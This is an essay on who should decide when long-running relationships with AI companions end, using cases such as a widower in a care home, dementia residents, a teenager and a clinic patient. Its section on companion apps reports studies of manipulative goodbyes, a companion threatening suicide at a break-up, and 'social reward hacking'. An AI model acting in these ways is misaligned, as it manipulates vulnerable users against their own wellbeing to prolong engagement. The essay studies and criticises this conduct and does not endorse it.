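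A nurse or doctor can recognise depression and knows what else the home could offer, but sees the resident only briefly and has little control over the software. Clinicians may end the contact to avoid blame, or let it continue because a contented resident makes less work. In *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings*, care staff and managers cared more about whether a robot improved residents' wellbeing than about whether residents mistook it for a real animal. That priority is humane, but staff also benefit when a resident is calm, so someone should check their view of his wellbeing against his own.

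The deployer has the most control and the most detailed records. It can see that his calls have been getting longer since March, but unless it is also the care home, it can't see that he has stopped going to the common room. A company loses his subscription if he leaves, while a care home might keep Nell to save staff time or drop her to save money.

The developer knows how its model behaves with many users and can make it less clingy for all of them at once, but it knows nothing about this man. It earns money when people use the model and saves money when it retires an old model.

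A regulator can demand records from every company and act for people who would never complain. But it has little direct contact with users, is under pressure to respond to scandals, and is likely to prefer rules that an inspector can check. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, warn that China's pairing of general regulations with detailed technical standards could produce both vague rules and overly prescriptive demands.

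### May an adult choose this attachment?

Adults can choose unsuitable friends and stay married to people their relatives dislike without anyone's permission. If the widower's calls harm no one else, the same freedom seems to cover them. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, reports that many users make this argument themselves, stressing their own part in choosing the relationship and rejecting the idea that it is a pathological substitute for a real one. The paper recommends educating users about informed consent and the signs of a healthy relationship, and leaving the form of the relationship to them. People who felt trapped by a companion may be less likely to join such a community, so the study can't show how freely the average user chooses.

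The main reply is that attachment can change the judgement a person uses to choose. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) develops this reply from a problem in AI safety. Developers try to align an AI with what people want, and usually assume that those wants are settled before people use it. In a long relationship, the AI helps to form those wants. It can also affect how people perceive its behaviour, and so the feedback they give it. If the widower rates Nell highly after two years, this could be because she served his preferences well or because she shaped them to fit what she offers.

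They call the harmful version "social reward hacking". An AI uses social cues to change what a person wants or perceives, and so gets more of what its training rewards, such as longer conversations or higher ratings, at the expense of the person's long-term wellbeing. Training on users' approval can produce this without anyone intending it.

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, quote a Replika user who knew that the companion was a program but still felt responsible for it. The user worried about what would happen to the companion if they could no longer talk to it, and so had avoided it for about a day. Someone in that position may keep using a companion out of duty long after wanting to stop. The paper distinguishes first-order agency, which is getting what one wants now, from second-order agency, which concerns what one wants to want. Selling a cigarette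 to a smoker who hopes to quit serves only the first. Knox and colleagues suspect that some people would choose a companion with no end date while also wishing to avoid what an endless relationship might do to them.

But this reply could justify too much. Love alters a wife's judgement of her husband, yet nobody thinks that justifies outside review of their marriage. Some AI attachments are different because a company may have shaped the bond to serve itself. That is a reason to restrict what the company may do to the widower, but only a weak reason to restrict him. Taking the decision away from him also gives it to someone whose judgement has its own distortions.

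*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, accepts forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support. This test applies to Claude's conduct and doesn't limit how long someone may rely on it. Anthropic earns money from that reliance, so someone else should check whether its models meet the test.

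It is hard to find a good moment for the reflection. Before his first call, the widower could not know what Nell would come to mean to him. After two years he is attached, and after losing her he would be grieving. Kirk and colleagues partly answer this by asking for systems that help users recognise patterns they would not endorse "if made aware of them". A nurse could show him how many hours he has spent on the phone, how often Nell has encouraged him to stay, and how often he sees other people compared with two years ago. If he still wants the calls after seeing this, his choice deserves a good deal of respect, even from people who would choose differently.

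According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the effects of AI companions appear to depend on the user, the chatbot's design and how people use it. The evidence therefore does not support the same default for everyone.

### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

The best evidence on deployers' interests is how their apps respond when a user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play a user 200 times per app, each time exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then saying goodbye. Two coders judged the replies.

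AI companions on five apps gave manipulative replies to an average of 37.4% of goodbyes: 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Those on a sixth app, Flourish, gave none. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and unlike the others it sold no premium extras at the time.

The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest the user was leaving too soon. About one in eight described physically holding the user back.

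De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye, and received a randomly assigned reply. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it. The table shows results from both experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
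|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| There is one more thing it wants to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| It complains that it never got an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| The user is leaving already? | 43 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| It exists solely for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

All five tactics kept people longer than a neutral farewell did, but not because people enjoyed the conversation more. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while anger led people to send brief retorts to the others. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

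The second row is the most worrying. The reply that kept people longest did not make them significantly more likely to quit than a neutral one, so a company that used it would have little reason to fear losing customers. Competition would not discourage the use of this reply, though it might discourage a companion from grabbing someone's arm.

The audit does not prove that the companies planned any of it. On three of the apps, the testers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a model trained on a lot of romantic fiction may produce clingy farewells without being instructed to. Flourish differs from the other apps in many ways besides how it makes money. But each company could have run the same test on its own product and corrected the result.

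The companions behaved this way after four exchanges, and in another experiment the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. De Freitas has since predicted that appeals to a user's sense of care will work better on people who are more attached, which could make the third year with a companion riskier than the first. Nobody has tested that prediction over months of use.

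### When an ending suits the deployer

A deployer does not always gain from keeping its users. Suppose it charges $20 a month and each hour of conversation costs it 50 cents. The widower talks for about 20 hours a month, which leaves the deployer $10 after costs. Someone who talks for ten hours a day costs it $150 a month, a loss of $130. With a flat fee, the deployer would gain from a rule that ended its heaviest users' relationships, and it could truthfully say that it was worried about them. If it sold advertising or charged by the minute, those users would be its best customers. Long relationships can also cost more if the deployer has to store years of notes or keep an old model running because people are used to it.

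Legal risk can push in the same direction. Knox and colleagues report that most American lawsuits over harmful technology have failed, but that several courts have treated failure-to-warn claims as potentially viable, at least where a company knew its product could do harm and did nothing. A supplier that looks for signs of dependence will acquire this knowledge. It may then decide that it is safest not to look, or to drop everyone it flags, and neither helps a man who has just told Nell that he can't manage without her.

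A deployer's reasons for a cap can be good, bad or mixed, and users can't tell which from the announcement. One useful check is whether the deployer would still want the cap if it had to spend any savings on other companionship for the people affected.

### An adult on a companion app

Suppose a 35-year-old woman has talked to the same character on a commercial app for three years. She has a job, sees friends, and thinks the relationship is good for her. She should decide how long it lasts, and the deployer's duty is mostly to keep her free to change her mind.

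That freedom is not guaranteed. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. When one woman wanted to break up with a companion that had become possessive, it threatened to kill itself. The threat frightened her enough that she was wary of trying another companion. Another participant's AI boyfriend would block her after arguments. She used up her free messages winning him back and then had to pay for more.

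Sixteen people are too few to show how common this is. Another user had based the suicidal character on someone from a book who had a mental illness, so the platform may not have written any of the threat. It could still have stopped it, and Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept a break-up gracefully. The app could also ask the 35-year-old woman once a year whether the relationship is still what she wants. A friend who thinks she is in trouble can say so, but shouldn't be able to have the character switched off.

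### A resident with dementia

Capacity is the ability to understand a particular decision, weigh it and express a choice. Someone can have it for one decision and lack it for another, so a diagnosis of dementia does not settle who decides about Nell. *Co-STAR* (2026) tested a robot in people's homes for a week. Dementia care managers helped find nine people with diagnosed dementia who could give informed consent, and their spouses or partners also consented where applicable. Agreeing to have the robot did not mean that a person would use it. The researchers asked everyone to use it daily, but one man completed eight sessions and another completed none.

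In nursing homes, other people more often consent on a resident's behalf. *Use of a Social Robot (LOVOT) for Persons With Dementia* describes a study in three Danish homes, where a spouse, daughter or son signed for most residents, though some gave their own consent. In *Distributed agency in HRI*, legal guardians consented for people with severe dementia. The researchers avoided asking residents questions because making decisions can overwhelm them. Residents still had some control, since only they could start close contact with the robot.

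Deusdad (2024) suggests in her review, *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia*, that advance directives, which people write while they can still decide, could help. She notes that researchers use non-verbal signs to judge whether someone consents, and warns that a resident who seems indifferent may not have accepted the robot. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* treats informed consent as essential to autonomy, partly because it gives people an active role in their care. A proxy's signature can't give residents that role, so staff should involve them even when someone else signs.

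All this work concerns bringing a robot into someone's life, usually for a few weeks. Someone who agrees to that has not agreed to have a companion taken away after two years.

Suppose the widower develops dementia in his third year with Nell. Staff should first find out whether he can still decide about the calls with help, perhaps by asking him in the morning, when he is clearest. If he can't, his daughter has to work out what he would want, which may differ from what she wants for him. This would be much easier if someone had asked him in his first year and written down his answer.

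His earlier wishes might not settle the question. He may have written that he would never want to talk to a machine if he could no longer tell that it was one. Now he can't tell, and he smiles whenever the phone rings. His earlier wish expressed his values, but he is the one who will spend his evenings in silence if the calls stop. Unless the calls are visibly harming him, his present pleasure seems the better guide, because stopping them would hurt him and he could no longer remember why he had wanted that.

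A planned ending also depends on his remembering it. If he forgets each time that Nell is leaving, every reminder will break the news to him again, and he may still wait for the phone on the evenings after she has gone. Staff might then be tempted to replace her with a new model under the same name without telling him. *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia* considers deception in the opposite situation, where carers want someone to accept a robot. It argues that deceiving the person would hardly be justified, because more help from care professionals is a better alternative. That alternative exists here too, though a home that bought Nell because it was short of staff may find it hard to provide.

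### A fifteen-year-old

A fifteen-year-old who has confided in one AI character for a year has a weaker claim to decide alone than an adult does. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research linking teenagers' use of AI companions with dependence, social withdrawal and reduced agency, and argue that corporate control of a platform can turn emotional attachment into economic dependence. It is also harder to judge what she would endorse on reflection, because her values are still forming, partly through these conversations. What she would endorse at 25 may depend on what happens now.

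Her parents are the obvious people to decide with her, but she may be talking to the character about them. In Chen and Hiniker's study, one young adult's companion responded to a family dispute over a concert by saying that her parents might not understand her and promising to stay by her side. Parents have good reason to object to that. But a girl whose father frightens her may have told the character things that he should not read. Singer and Sheehan describe a provision in the draft of China's rules that would have let guardians receive summaries of a child's chats. Giving parents that power without exceptions is risky.

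A reasonable arrangement would let a minor's parents limit her hours and the type of character she talks to, but keep her conversations private unless she is in danger. If she and her parents disagree about ending a long relationship with an AI, a school counsellor or doctor could hear both sides. The deployer should not make the final decision, although a deployer that bars minors altogether has already done so.

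### A patient with an end date

Suppose a clinic offers a patient eight weeks with an AI to help her sleep after a bereavement, and she and her clinician agree on the end date at the start. In week seven she may feel attached and want to continue. Her earlier decision has more authority than the widower's old note would, because she made it recently, knows why she made it, and can still discuss it.

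The clinician should decide whether a patient needs more treatment, under the duties that already govern how clinicians end care. The clinic may want to give the patient's place to someone on its waiting list, so she should be able to ask for a second opinion. The supplier has an interest in keeping her. As soon as her sessions end, it could offer her the same voice for a monthly fee, turning a course of treatment into an open-ended relationship that no clinician had recommended. The clinic's contract with the supplier should forbid such offers.

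### Four ways to make the decision

These cases need different decision-makers, and so different procedures. In the table, "author's own" marks a proposal that none of the works cited makes.

| Procedure | Who decides | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | The deployer, in advance, for everyone | Author's own, as a rule for companions; Knox and colleagues' designed endings are the closest proposal |
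| Default ending that the user can override | The user | Author's own |
| Review on set dates, or sooner if there are signs of harm | The user or proxy, with an independent reviewer | Knox and colleagues propose tracking signs of harm, and Kirk and colleagues propose flagging them; the dates and reviewer are the author's own |
| Outside approval before a deployer ends a relationship | An independent body | Author's own; Knox and colleagues propose oversight bodies, but not this power |

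A fixed cap is cheap to run and predictable, and it stops a deployer from singling out users it wants to lose. But it is the only one of the four options that ignores how the person is doing. Knox and colleagues want companions to have natural endings, but ones that come from the story or from the companion's growing independence. They mention Tamagotchis, the electronic pets of the 1990s. Children were upset when a neglected one died, but some well-kept ones grew up, found a partner and left. Knox and colleagues expect users to object vehemently to a companion with a programmed death.

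A default with an override respects autonomy better. At two years, somebody asks the widower whether he wants to continue, and the calls stop unless he says yes. But the most dependent users will always say yes, so the rule will mainly end relationships that people hardly cared about. It could still help someone who has half wanted to stop for months but never had an occasion to. A person should ask the question, because Nell might plead. If someone is ill, depressed or forgetful, the calls should continue when they don't reply, or the home will cut people off for failing to answer a letter.

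A review can consider each person individually, but it depends on how reliably the signs it uses indicate harm. Knox and colleagues suggest watching for social withdrawal, or for talk of making large sacrifices to protect the companion. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 long-standing users are being harmed, and that a screening method catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It will flag 40 people who are being harmed and 95 who are not, so about 70% of the flags will be false alarms. That error rate would be far too high for ending relationships automatically, but acceptable if each of the 135 flagged users had a conversation with a nurse instead. A fixed cap would eventually reach all 50 harmed users, but it would also end 950 relationships that were doing no harm.

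The set dates are meant to catch the ten people the screening missed. The reviewer should not work for the supplier, which might ignore flags on profitable users and act on flags on expensive ones. China's draft rules would have left this conflict of interest in place, because providers themselves would have assessed users' emotions and dependence and then intervened. Adults with decision-making capacity should be able to refuse the monitoring.

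Outside approval guards against the opposite danger, that a deployer will end a relationship the user wants to keep. The deployer would have to explain its reasons and show what it had arranged instead. A care home could use a small panel that included an advocate for residents. It could also let staff suspend a companion immediately for giving dangerous advice, and the panel would decide afterwards. A panel could not hear every case for an app with millions of users, but a regulator could approve one closure plan covering all users.

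A panel can't make a bankrupt company keep its servers running, so requiring its approval would work only if the company had already set aside money or found a successor. Knox and colleagues recommend publishing such a plan at launch, possibly with a commitment to hand the service to a steward. The requirement might also deter some suppliers from serving care homes. A home could reduce that risk by requiring approval only when the resident objects or can't speak for himself, because in those cases nobody else can stop the deployer.
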